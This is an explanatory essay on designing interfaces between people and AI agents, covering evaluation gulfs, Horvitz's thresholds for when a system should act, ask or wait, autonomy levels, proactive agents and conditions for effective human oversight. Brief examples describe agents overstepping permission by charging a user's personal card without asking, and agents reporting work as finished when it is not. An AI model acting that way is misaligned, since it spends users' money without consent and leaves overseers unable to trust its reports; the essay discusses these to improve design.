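# Designing the interfaces between people and AI systems

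## What an interface to an AI system is and why it is hard to design

An interface is the part of a computer system that a person uses directly, including the screen, the keys and the messages exchanged. The field that studies interfaces, human-computer interaction, developed around software that does one known thing each time someone presses a button. AI systems fit that description poorly. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, accepts a request in ordinary words and composes an answer that nobody wrote in advance. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, editing files and sending messages.

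The interface to an AI system is everything through which a person instructs the system, sees its work and intervenes in it. This includes default settings, notifications and the form of the answers, as well as the screen. Defaults are included because they affect what the system does even when nobody changes them. The form of an answer is included because an itemised list of changes gives the reader a much better chance of spotting a mistake than a one-line "done" does.

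Instructing, seeing and intervening are separate jobs, and a product can do one well and another badly. Liang, Barik and colleagues (2025) found much the same division in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*. They reviewed eleven agents that operate screens on a user's behalf, interviewed eight practitioners, and watched 20 people work with a mock agent that a researcher secretly controlled. They sorted the design questions into 21 groups under four headings: the user's query, the explainability of the agent's activities, user control, and the user's mental model. The first three match instructing, seeing and intervening. The mental model is what the person believes the agent can do and access, and it affects all three. The 20 sessions revealed no new groups, though their tasks covered only holiday rentals and online shopping.

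*Interactive AI Alignment* (2023) divides the same problem differently. A person and an AI system have to agree on the outcome, on how the system will produce it, and on whether the result meets the aim. This division makes it clearer than the word "seeing" does that watching the work and checking the result are different activities. If an agent finishes while its user is at lunch, the user can only check the result.

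### One request through three interfaces

Suppose a consultant wants to move Friday's meeting and tell the client. She opens the Friday entry in a calendar program, and a form shows the date, time, room and guest list. She picks Monday at two. Nothing changes until she presses "save", and she can close the window at any point before then. Then she writes to the client herself. She has to do all the work, but doing it herself means she knows which meeting moved.

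In a chat window with no tools behind it, she types the request in one line, and the system writes a polite message to the client and perhaps reminds her to update the calendar. It is now easier for her to give the instruction, and she can read the whole message and decide not to send it. But she can no longer see the calendar, so if the draft proposes a Monday slot when she will be on a plane, nothing on the screen shows her the clash.

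An agent with access to her calendar and mail turns the same line into a series of actions. It looks up Friday, finds two meetings, picks one, searches for a free slot, changes the entry and emails the client. The calendar program may also notify six other guests. The designers decide whether she sees a plan beforehand, each step as it happens, or a single sentence at the end. How much she can stop depends on whether there is a stop button, whether she is looking, and how far the agent has got. Afterwards, she can move the meeting back, but she can't unsend the email.

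### From typed commands to standing agents

The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen (2023), in *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years*, divides the history of interfaces into three periods. In the first, from about 1945, users handed the machine a complete batch of work and waited. In the second, users gave commands and took turns with the computer. Nielsen includes the graphical screen in this second period because, he argues, clicking an icon is still an order for one step. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, saw a bigger break between typed commands and graphical screens. With typed commands, they wrote, the user holds a conversation about a world hidden behind the interface. On a graphical screen, the user drags the file, or something that behaves like it, and sees the effect at once. Ben Shneiderman had already named this style direct manipulation.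 The 1985 paper traces the graphical screen back to Sketchpad, Ivan Sutherland's drawing program of 1963, whose ideas needed 20 years and cheaper hardware to spread.

Chat interfaces brought back conversation with the computer. In this style, Nielsen's third period, the user states the result wanted and the system works out the procedure. In *Direct manipulation*, part of a retrospective on the Xerox Star, an early office computer with a graphical screen, Johnson and Roberts had already observed that direct manipulation leads people to think of software as a tool, while natural language leads them to think of an assistant or coworker. In 2024 and 2025 companies released agents, such as OpenAI's Operator, that click and type in other programs. By 2026 there were products like OpenAI's Dots. 虎嗅网's *当AI开始替你行动，界面开始不再像界面* (2026), a Chinese article on the new agents, describes Dots as a resident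 agent with continuing responsibilities after the user has left. Nielsen, in *Intent by Discovery*, sees this as a return to the oldest style, in which the user hands over the work and waits.

### Three gulfs

Hutchins and colleagues wanted to explain why some interfaces feel effortless. They explained it in terms of the distance between a person's goals and the machine, and described two gulfs that the person has to cross. The gulf of execution is crossed when the person turns what they want into actions the system accepts. They cross the gulf of evaluation by finding out what happened and whether it was what they wanted.

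Norman later explained the gulfs of execution and evaluation with a jammed filing cabinet in *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013). The handle makes it obvious that the drawer should be pulled. Once the drawer sticks, a person can't tell from the cabinet what to try next, or whether a twist or a shove has helped. Norman divides the whole cycle of action into seven stages: forming a goal, planning an action, specifying it, performing it, perceiving the result, interpreting it and comparing it with the goal.

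An interface can display all the information a user needs and still leave a gulf of evaluation if the user has to work out what it means. Hutchins and colleagues give the example of an operator who wants to control how fast the water rises in a tank. If the gauge shows only the current level, the operator has to watch it and calculate the rate mentally. A gauge that shows the rate of change gives the operator that information directly. Much the same principle applies to agents. *SPEAR* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has booked a flight. A useful report states the price and notes that the plane lands 30 minutes after the user's deadline. The interface also shows options to find an earlier flight or view the cancellation terms. The report helps with evaluation, and the options help with execution by showing the user what they can do about the problem.

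Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, argue that language models narrow the gulf of execution, because users can ask for what they want in plain words, but may widen the gulf of evaluation, because the same words can produce many different outputs. They add an earlier gulf, the gulf of envisioning, which is the distance between a user's first vague intention and a prompt that takes into account what the model could produce. Norman's stages largely presuppose that the user has an intention. Someone who clicks "bold" wants bold type, but someone who asks a language model for a toast for Taylor may not yet have decided how long it should be, whether it should be funny, or whether it should mention golf.

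The gulf of envisioning has three parts. The capability gap is not knowing how to set up the task so that the model can do it. The instruction gap is not knowing how to put the request into words. The intentionality gap is not knowing what a good result would look like, because the user has skipped the thinking that doing the job by hand would have required. The intentionality gap needs a different remedy from the gulf of evaluation, though the two are easy to confuse. Clearer feedback helps a person who cannot tell what the system did, but it does little for a person who never decided what they wanted. For example, the consultant may realize only when she reads the sent email that she would rather not have given the client a reason for the change.

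This argument comes from cognitive science and is illustrated with three interfaces of its time, but it includes no data on how often people run into each gap. Part of it is probably out of date, since the worry that small changes in wording can greatly change the output was about the models of 2023. Better models can most plausibly close the instruction gap, but no model can look up a decision the user has not made. Researchers still find all three gulfs useful for sorting what goes wrong. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), participants liked seeing an agent's work broken into steps, but they had difficulties with each gulf. Some read the explanation for a step and still could not judge whether the agent had chosen well, and three wanted to ask the agent follow-up questions.

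### Why ordinary design method strains

Designers normally try to solve a problem before anyone writes much code. They sketch screens, build a rough mock-up, watch people use it and revise. This works because they can list what the software will do. For example, a login page has to handle a correct password, a wrong one and a forgotten one, and a designer can draw all three cases in an afternoon.

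In *Re-examining Whether, Why, and How Human-AI Interaction Is Uniquely Difficult to Design*, Yang, Steinfeld and colleagues (2020) asked whether this method fails for AI, given that designers routinely work with complicated technology. Drawing on design projects, studies of practitioners and their own teaching, they traced the difficulty to two properties of AI.

Two properties of AI systems make their interfaces hard to design. The first is capability uncertainty. When designers sketch an interface, they don't know quite what the system will be able to do or how well it will do it. They know more once a working version exists, but by then the design is hard to change. Even with a working version, it is hard to anticipate what a particular person will get from the system in a particular situation. The second property is output complexity. A face detector either finds a face or does not,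 while a voice assistant has more possible replies than a designer could draw.

The paper uses these two properties to define a scale of four levels. Level 1 systems learn from a fixed body of data and produce a few known outputs, and ordinary design methods suit them well. Level 4 systems, such as search engines, news feeds and automatic email replies, keep learning after release and produce open-ended outputs. A mock-up that follows simple rules can stand in for a system only at the lower two levels. The scale measures how hard a system is to design, not how dangerous it is. Yang's dissertation, *Profiling Artificial Intelligence as a Material for User Experience Design* (2020), puts a tool that helps doctors with life-and-death treatment decisions at Level 1 and a writing aid at Level 4.

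When Yang, Cranshaw and colleagues (2019) set out to design a writing aid in *Sketching NLP*, they ended up devising a new format for sketching language interactions and a new way of prototyping in which a person plays the machine. However, a person tends to understand the request, and the designer most needs to see what happens when the system does not.

The 2020 account predates ChatGPT and rests on cases its authors selected, but Liang and colleagues judge that both problems it describes persist. They also judge that output complexity has grown, since a generative system can return any text or image. Unlike a strict Level 4 system, many language models do not learn between releases. But a company can replace the model without changing the interface, so the designer faces much the same problem of designing for a system that changes.

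Agents that work for hours create further design problems. They make changes in other programs and then report on them, but according to *Task-State Governance* (2026), what an agent reports as finished often differs from the real state of the application. Test scores are also a limited guide to capability. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) cites evidence that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written patches that pass a benchmark. Nielsen expects runs of 30 hours or even days, after which people will have forgotten what they asked for, and points out that undoing is harder once the system has sent an email or booked a ticket. Designers usually catch such problems in a usability laboratory, but an hour-long session is too short to cover one of these runs.

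### Where the interface stops and the model starts

Model behaviour is what the trained model does with a given input, and the interface is what surrounds the model. A rough way to tell them apart is to imagine putting the same model into a different product. The new product may have no stop button, or it may save an email to a client as a draft instead of sending it immediately. These differences belong to the interface. The model's ability to notice that there are two meetings on Friday is model behaviour, because it would carry over to the new product.

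*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 documented incidents with deployed systems into 12 kinds of failure. It concludes that the deployment configuration, not the model alone, determines what users can know, see, stop and undo when an agent goes wrong. All 12 kinds occurred at both levels of autonomy the study compares, so giving an agent less freedom did not rule any of them out. A collection of incidents can show that a supposed safeguard has let a failure through, but not how common a failure is, because uses that go well are not reported.

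Part of an interface never appears on a screen. The interface designer Birman writes in *Interfaces in the Age of AI* that design work includes deciding which actions a product offers to agents, what to call them, what data they accept and what they return. If a calendar offers no way to save a change as a proposal, even a cautious agent cannot make one.

Clarifying questions blur the line between model and interface. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, scores models on whether they ask for missing information, while Nielsen treats the quality of such questions as a measure of usability. Both approaches are reasonable, because a clarifying question helps only if the model asks it and the interface gets it to the user. In the consultant's case, the model has to detect that "Friday's meeting" is ambiguous and determine that the doubt is worth an interruption. The interface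 has to put the question where she will see it, show her both meetings, pause the work in the meantime, and determine what happens if she does not reply for three hours. This overlap also complicates research, because an experiment that compares two interfaces on one model may partly measure that model's habits, and the next release can change the result.

### Kinds of evidence

Theory can explain why a difficulty should arise and which remedies would not address its cause, but not how often people run into it. To measure a design's effects, researchers use controlled experiments. If they randomly assign people to two versions of a design, they can attribute the difference in results to the design, at least for the tasks and model tested. But participants usually have little to lose, and sessions are seldom long enough for them to get bored or form habits.

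Usage logs and field studies record people doing their own work over weeks or months. But those people also choose their own settings, so if a log shows experienced users approving more actions automatically, we can't determine from the log alone whether experience made them more trusting or the cautious users stopped using the system. Case reports from product teams describe decisions and breakdowns that no laboratory would stage, but the companies writing them have an interest in how the events are presented. Design guidelines, technical protocols and laws show what somebody has asked for or required, but finding out whether a rule helps users takes an experiment or a field study.

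## Theory: when a system should act, ask or wait

An agent with access to someone's calendar and mail can act, ask first, or do nothing. Researchers worked out a theory of this choice in the late 1990s, after an argument about whether software should make it at all.

### The debate of 1997

Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes's *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997) presents their debates at two conferences. Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, defended direct manipulation. Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, built software agents, by which she meant programs that learn a user's habits and take the initiative on the user's behalf.

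Shneiderman based his case on responsibility, arguing that people will answer for what a computer does only if they understand the display, can predict what their actions will do and feel in control. He also thought designers underrated the human eye. In one of his examples, a plot showed how long each of 4,700 young offenders had waited for a treatment decision. Some odd yellow lines looked like a bug, but when his team clicked on them, they turned out to be drug arrests from one county on one day. Nobody would have known to program an agent to look for that. In emergencies, he added, pilots and control-room operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off, even when it might have helped. A colleague at the second debate had a similar problem with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, not knowing that it focused on the centre of the frame, and came back with almost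 no usable photographs.

Maes did not object to good displays, but she argued that computing had changed. Twenty years earlier, users had put every file on their machines themselves. By 1997, people with no training were facing a Web that changed constantly without them, and they had more and more to keep track of. Better controls would not help people who had no time to use them. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would still want somebody else to repair it. One of her group's agents, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods on a user's behalf. The owner of a CD could set an asking price of $12, a minimum of $9 and a deadline of two months, and the agent did the haggling.

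By the end of their debate, Maes and Shneiderman agreed on a good deal. Maes said that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it. Shneiderman accepted software that adapts out of sight, as a car engine adjusts its fuel mixture, as long as the behaviour users see stays predictable. But when someone in the audience asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes answered that she had been working on problems where a mistake, such as suggesting the wrong web page, does little harm. Her case for delegation has held up better than Shneiderman's remark that natural-language interfaces had not been a success. However, agents that send email and spend money no longer meet her condition that mistakes do little harm, and neither she nor Shneiderman had a rule for cases where mistakes are more serious.

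### A threshold for acting

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz gave a theory of when a system should act, ask or wait. "Mixed initiative" means that either the person or the system can take the next step. Horvitz's test system at Microsoft, LookOut, ran on top of the Outlook mail and calendar program. Each time the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to correct.

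Horvitz lists twelve principles, which cover more than whether to act, ask or wait. The automation should be worth having. The system should allow for the chance that it is wrong about the user's goal, consider what the user is paying attention to, weigh the benefits of acting against the drawbacks, and ask when an answer would settle an important doubt. The user should be able to start it, stop it and refine what it produces. Bad guesses should be easy to dismiss, and a system that is unsure should attempt less. For example, when LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. Under the last three principles, the system should behave politely, remember recent exchanges and keep learning.

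The decision itself takes a few lines of algebra. Let p be the probability that the user has the goal, given the evidence, which for LookOut was the text of the email. The system can act or wait, and the user either has the goal or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Give each a utility, a number for how good that outcome is for the user. Write A₁ for the utility of acting when the goal is present and A₀ for acting when it is absent, and W₁ and W₀ for waiting in the same two cases. The expected utility of each choice is the average over the two cases, weighted by their probabilities:

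Acting: p·A₁ + (1 − p)·A₀

Waiting: p·W₁ + (1 − p)·W₀

Acting is better when

p·(A₁ − W₁) > (1 − p)·(W₀ − A₀)

The left side is the expected gain from helping someone who wants help. The right side is the expected harm from intruding on someone who doesn't. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = (W₀ − A₀) / [(W₀ − A₀) + (A₁ − W₁)]

If the harm of intruding equals the gain from helping, the system should act whenever p is above 0.5. If the harm is nine times the gain, p must be above 0.9.

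The threshold changes with circumstances because the utilities change. It rises when the user is deep in other work, because an unwanted window is then more disruptive. It falls when she is in a hurry, because missing help matters more to her, and when her screen is bigger, because an unwanted calendar covers less of what she was reading. Horvitz found that timing also mattered. Users spent longer on long messages before they were ready for the calendar, so LookOut delayed its offer according to the length of the email.

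### Asking as a third option

A question has utilities of its own. Asking first is usually a little worse than going straight ahead with something the user wants, and a good deal better than doing something she doesn't want. Suppose the numbers are these:

| Choice | Goal present | Goal absent | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | p |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.1p |
| Wait | 0.4 | 1 | 1 − 0.6p |

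Asking is better than waiting when 0.7 + 0.1p is greater than 1 − 0.6p, which happens above p = 0.43. Acting is better than asking when p is greater than 0.7 + 0.1p, which happens above p = 0.78. A system that could not ask would switch from waiting to acting at p = 0.625, so the option to ask replaces waiting between 0.43 and 0.625 and acting between 0.625 and 0.78. At p = 0.6, for instance, asking is worth 0.76, waiting 0.64 and acting 0.60.

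LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. If a user ignored one of its questions, LookOut removed the question after a while. It waited longer for a reply when the user was more likely to want the service.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Suppose the action is sending an email to a client, and a wrong email has a utility of −10 instead of 0, with the other utilities unchanged. Utilities can fall outside Horvitz's zero-to-one scale because the thresholds depend only on the relative sizes of the gaps between them. The expected utility of acting becomes 11p − 10, and acting beats asking only above p = 0.98. The threshold between waiting and asking stays at 0.43. A system that is 90% sure would have acted before and should now ask. The highest chance of error at which it should act has dropped from 22% to just under 2%.

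At a utility of −100, the threshold is 0.998. It never reaches 1, but few systems can be that sure of what a person wants, so in practice a system should ask before taking an irreversible action.

Another remedy is to make mistakes less harmful. If the mail program holds each message for ten minutes and the user catches most of the bad ones, the average value of a wrong email might rise from −10 to −1. The threshold then drops to 0.89, so a system that is 90% sure can send the email without asking. Improving the model so that it is 95% sure would not be enough to meet the original threshold of 0.98. A designer who wants fewer interruptions may therefore do better to improve the undo feature than the model.

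### Where the rule breaks down

The formula needs utilities, which nobody knows. Whoever sets the utility of a wrong email at −10 instead of −1 largely determines how often the agent will ask. Utilities also differ between people. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants in group chats, uses timing judgments from the people who took part in the conversations and treats their persistent disagreement as real variation instead of error. In a group, it isn't even clear whose utilities should count, since an agent that moves a meeting with six guests interrupts all six.

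It also needs a reliable p. A system is well calibrated if the things it rates as 90% likely turn out true 90% of the time. Suppose it reports 0.99 but is right only 90% of the time. With the minor mistake in the table, this does no harm, because acting is still worth more on average (0.90) than asking (0.79). With the −10 email, acting is worth −0.1 on average. Overconfidence therefore does the most harm where mistakes are serious. If the actions that risk such mistakes are also rare, the designer has few past cases for checking the estimates. LookOut only had to estimate whether a goal was present or absent, and it had about 1,000 sorted emails to learn from. An agent that accepts any request has to handle goals that are not simply present or absent. For example, the user may well want the meeting moved, but not to Monday.

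Finally, the table treats every question as equally disruptive, but the tenth question of the morning bothers a user more than the first. The disruption also depends on the work. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) cites research in which programmers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. In the example, a small increase in annoyance, which lowers both utilities for asking by 0.14, is enough that the system never asks. It then switches directly from waiting to acting at about 0.63, where before it would have held off acting until 0.78, so it acts on weaker evidence when the user is tired of questions.

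That calculation still assumes she reads the questions, and she may not if she has approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from approving many prompts in a row. If she approves one unwanted email in ten, the value of asking when the goal is absent falls from 0.7 to −0.37, and asking beats waiting only when the probability that she has the goal is above 0.77. Horvitz's framework allows for this because its utilities can change with context, but it means a designer cannot set the thresholds once and leave them.

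### Five roles for the user

Horvitz's rule handles one action at a time, but a product team also has to decide how involved the user will be in the work as a whole. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without user involvement. It describes five levels, each named after the user's role.

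| User's role | What the agent does | Controls the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on demand and leaves the planning to the user | Ownership of the plan; the agent acts only on request or after approval |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Handover of control in both directions; a shared view of progress |
| Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and seeks the user's knowledge and preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes and no |
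| Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Approval requests for consequential actions; a way to set when they appear |
| Observer | Makes every decision | An emergency off switch |

They run one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, through all five levels with the same model and tools. The operator does the searching while the agent suggests queries. The collaborator edits the agent's plan, keeps the data analysis and gives the agent the reading. The consultant can comment on the plan and pause the work but may have no way to take over. The approver supplies passwords and confirms the format of the report. The observer can follow the activity log and gets a finished document. The difference between consultant and approver is easy to miss. The agent asks a consultant what the report should look like, but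 asks an approver only whether the format it has already picked will do.

Scales like this are an old idea. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five roles to sort companies' agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Feng and colleagues add the claim that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can be required to consult its user before each step, and a weak one can run unattended if its task is simple enough. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to act on an intention and which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs unsupervised all day has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

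According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, Morris and colleagues tie autonomy more closely to capability, suggesting that agents reach higher levels of autonomy as their capabilities progress. The two positions are partly compatible, because designers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, but only within the limits of its capability. They can always restrict a capable agent, but they can't make a weak one fit for hard, unsupervised work just by deciding to.

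The test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy shows how hard it is to separate an agent's autonomy from its capability. An evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it falls short of a pass mark, the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation, and so on, until it passes. The least involvement that suffices determines the level. But a better model would need less help and so score as more autonomous, even if the product around it had not changed. The test measures how much help an agent needs, which is useful to know, but not how much involvement its designers chose.

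Assigning a single level to a whole agent also hides differences between its actions. With the utilities used earlier, an agent that is 90% sure should open a calendar entry without asking but ask before it emails a client. Its user is close to an observer for the first action and an approver for the second. The approver level partly allows for this, since users can set which actions need approval. I expect the roles to be most useful when a team assigns them to kinds of action rather than products.

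### Agreeing on the goal, the process and the result

Horvitz's rule and the five roles both deal with who decides. *Interactive AI Alignment*, by Michael Terry and four colleagues, starts from what the person and the system need to agree on. Specification alignment is agreement on the intended outcome, process alignment is agreement on how to produce it, and evaluation alignment is agreement on the result.

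The user and the system don't always have to agree on the goal before the system acts. A programming assistant that suggests the next few lines can guess, because ignoring a bad suggestion takes less time than describing the code in advance. When actions are costly, unsafe or impossible to undo, the user should be able to check the system's interpretation first, according to the paper. This matches the conclusion from the 0.98 threshold, but the paper reaches it without using probabilities.

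The framework is most helpful where Horvitz's single probability, p, combines several questions. *SPEAR*, which builds on it, describes an agent that a user has told to book a flight to a conference. The company payment account has expired, so the agent uses the personal card saved on the booking page and reports that all is set. The user wanted the flight, but the agent never asked whether she wanted to pay for it herself. An agent that tracks only the probability that she wants the flight will be confident and go ahead. It needs to estimate separately whether she would want each choice it makes along the way, or at least each one she would care about.

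Process alignment is hard when the system works in a way that people don't. One remedy is what Terry and colleagues call a surrogate process, a simplified account of the work that the user can edit. In a spreadsheet tool they describe, the system writes code, translates it into plain-language steps, and generates new code from the steps after the user edits them. Evaluation alignment can mean helping the user verify that the output does what they wanted or, which is harder, helping them understand it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that a model can give correct answers and still fail its users if they can't verify them, and that a test that scores only the answers will miss this. Terry and colleagues doubt that design can ever completely solve this problem, since a sufficiently advanced system may produce work that its user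 cannot check.

### Agents that start work unprompted

By 2026 some agents no longer waited for a request. Bui and Evangelopoulos call this proactivity, which they define as deciding whether and when to act without a prompt. They distinguish it from autonomy, which is acting without supervision. A coding agent that works for ten hours on one command is autonomous but not proactive. An agent is proactive if it notices a failing test overnight and asks in the morning whether to fix it, though it needs little autonomy to do so. Running on a schedule does not make an agent proactive. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a timer starts the interaction, but at a time the user chose in advance.

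Of the three schemes, Horvitz's fits these agents best, because LookOut also offered help that nobody had requested. But LookOut had only one service to offer and one natural moment to offer it, when the user opened an email. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) notes that the theory settles only when to activate a candidate service within a bounded interaction. An agent that watches mail, files and calendars all day first has to come up with the candidates, and the formula has no term for that. Deciding about each event separately can also produce too many questions. If 20 events in a day each have a 50% chance of mattering, asking is the right choice for each one considered alone, but the user gets 20 questions, about ten of them pointless.

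In the table, waiting is a final choice with a fixed value, but a standing agent that stays silent now can speak in ten minutes, when the user may have dealt with the matter herself or made her wishes clearer. Tang and colleagues therefore give silence an option value, which makes it worth more than the one-off calculation suggests. They also add a fourth choice between asking and acting, called assisting, in which the agent prepares a suggestion or draft that the user can reject. There is little sign that products work this way. Bui and Evangelopoulos looked through public material on five deployed coding agents and found none that described calculating how much an interruption would burden the user or treating silence as an explicit choice, though companies may well do things they don't document.

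The five roles fit less well. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, so strictly speaking, an agent that starts by itself has no user. The obvious fix is to count the person who installed it as the user. The roles then describe well enough what happens once work is under way, and even the operator level allows an agent to make unrequested suggestions. But the list of controls doesn't include a way to limit what the agent may start, which this person would need early on.

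Terry and colleagues say they deal mostly with explicit requests, and their framework is harder to apply when there is no request. The user and the system must first agree on whether the user wants anything done at all. At the end, the result is harder to check because the user never formed a goal to compare it with.

All three schemes also need a clearer account of permission. In Horvitz's formula, a high enough probability can justify any action whose potential harm is finite. Tang and colleagues treat authorization as a hard limit that no expected benefit can outweigh. Their model keeps a separate record of what the user has permitted, which only a verified grant, change or withdrawal can alter. Neither a near-certain guess that she would agree nor her acceptance of something similar last week counts as permission. *SPEAR* shows why past acceptance should not count. A user lets the agent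 charge her personal card once, while the company account is down. The agent proposes the card again on later trips, she accepts because it is convenient, and she is soon routinely advancing her employer's travel costs. The suggested remedy is for the agent to tell her when the company account is working again and ask whether to switch back.

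## Theory: what a person needs in order to oversee an AI system

A rule for when an agent should ask is only useful if the person it asks can give a good answer. Suppose the consultant's agent shows her a permission prompt, a request to approve a specific action before the agent takes it, that reads "Send email to client?" She can't see the text of the email, she doesn't know which of Friday's two meetings the agent has moved, and she is about to go into another meeting. She can click "yes" or "no", but she is hardly more likely to catch a mistake than if the agent had never asked. The prompt may even do harm. Khadar, Cecil and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI CHAOS!* that poorly designed oversight can lead people to believe that somebody is checking when nobody is.

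### The conditions for effective oversight

Oversight means that a person monitors an AI system and can detect errors and intervene. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take its main purpose to be reducing risk and identify four conditions an overseer must meet to do that. Causal power is the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. Epistemic access is knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and pick an action that would reduce it. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through, which people can lose when they are exhausted or the job is so dull that their minds wander. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. Any of these can be missing on its own. For example, an overseer with a broken stop button may know exactly what is going wrong but be unable to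 do anything about it.

On this account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for the outcome, so an employer can't make someone responsible just by putting their name on an approval. People seem to feel this themselves. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than overseers who had a choice.

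*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) splits the knowledge condition into three parts: the information has to be available, the overseer has to notice it, and the overseer has to interpret it correctly. If the text of the email is behind a "details" link, it is available, but the consultant may not notice it. If she reads it and doesn't realise that "our Friday meeting" is the wrong one, she has noticed it but misinterpreted it. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), also lists time and resources among the things an overseer needs.

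An interface can supply some of these things much more easily than others:

| The overseer needs | An interface can supply | An interface cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The action and its likely effects, shown in advance | Facts that nobody recorded |
| Understanding | Plain wording, comparisons, warnings about oddities | Knowledge of the work itself |
| Power to intervene | Ways to stop, edit, undo and take over | Permission from an employer to use them |
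| Time | A pause while the person decides | Free hours in the working day |
| Motive | Less tedious work | A reason to care about the result |

Sterz and colleagues are stricter than this table. They list examples of technical features that help oversight and mark every one as contributing to causal power or epistemic access, and none to self-control or intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and research on job satisfaction, suggests more optimistically that a stimulating task and some autonomy can support attention and good intentions. An interface can certainly undermine both. Sterz and colleagues note that overseers may stop overriding a system's outputs if they have to file a report each time. A designer creates a smaller version of this problem when approving an output takes one click but rejecting it means filling in a form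 with four fields.

### Who can oversee what

So far the overseer has been the user, but several other people can do the job. Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In the systemic layer, a developer notices that the system has got worse over many patients and retrains it. In the compliance layer, a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining. These are roles, so one person can have several. For AI products more generally, there are at least five kinds of overseer:

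| Overseer | Well placed to catch | Needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| User | A wrong step in their own task | The next action, in time to stop it |
| Administrator | An agent with too much access | Permissions and activity across the organisation |
| Developer's monitoring staff | A fault that recurs across many users | Combined records from many runs |
| Auditor | A breach of a rule or contract | Complete records of past actions |
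| Affected person | Harm to themselves | That an AI system took part, and how to object |

Designers largely decide which of these people can do their part. If a hiring tool shows a recruiter one applicant at a time, she can spot a misread CV, but she can't see that the tool ranks women lower across 3,000 applications. Someone with the totals could notice that pattern and still miss the misread CV. If only the vendor's staff get the totals, the employer has no way to check for discrimination, however conscientious the recruiter is. Default settings matter as much as what the screen shows. If the product deletes its records after 30 days unless someone changes a setting, an applicant who complains in the third month will have left it too late for anyone to examine them.

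The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers oversight of systems in use potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. But the people who can step in usually see only individual cases, and they may also have other goals. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to invite the best candidates while watching for unfairness in the tool that ranks them. The user of an agent is in a similar position, because refusing any of its actions delays work she wants done.

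Adding overseers does not guarantee better oversight. Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring case and found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other. But informal overseers can help. In a talk at the Dagstuhl seminar, Motahhare Eslami described users who investigated harmful algorithms on their own and found problems that expert audits had missed.

### The irony of automation

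In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) used examples from process plants and flight decks to explain why supervising a machine can be harder than doing the task by hand. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate, which usually include taking over when something goes wrong.

By then the operator is badly prepared to take over. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Skills fade without use, so someone who has only watched the controls for a long time may have become a beginner again. The operator also lacks context, because a sudden takeover leaves no time to study the process first. Bainbridge observed that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift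 to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Watching for trouble doesn't work well either. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can detect trouble instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can hardly judge whether each decision is right, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

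These problems affect some kinds of oversight of AI agents more than others. Someone who asks an agent for code in a language she barely knows has something close to Bainbridge's impossible task. But the consultant is still the best judge of which meeting she meant and what she wants her client to know, however capable the agent becomes. People may therefore be able to oversee an agent's goals well for longer than they can oversee its methods.

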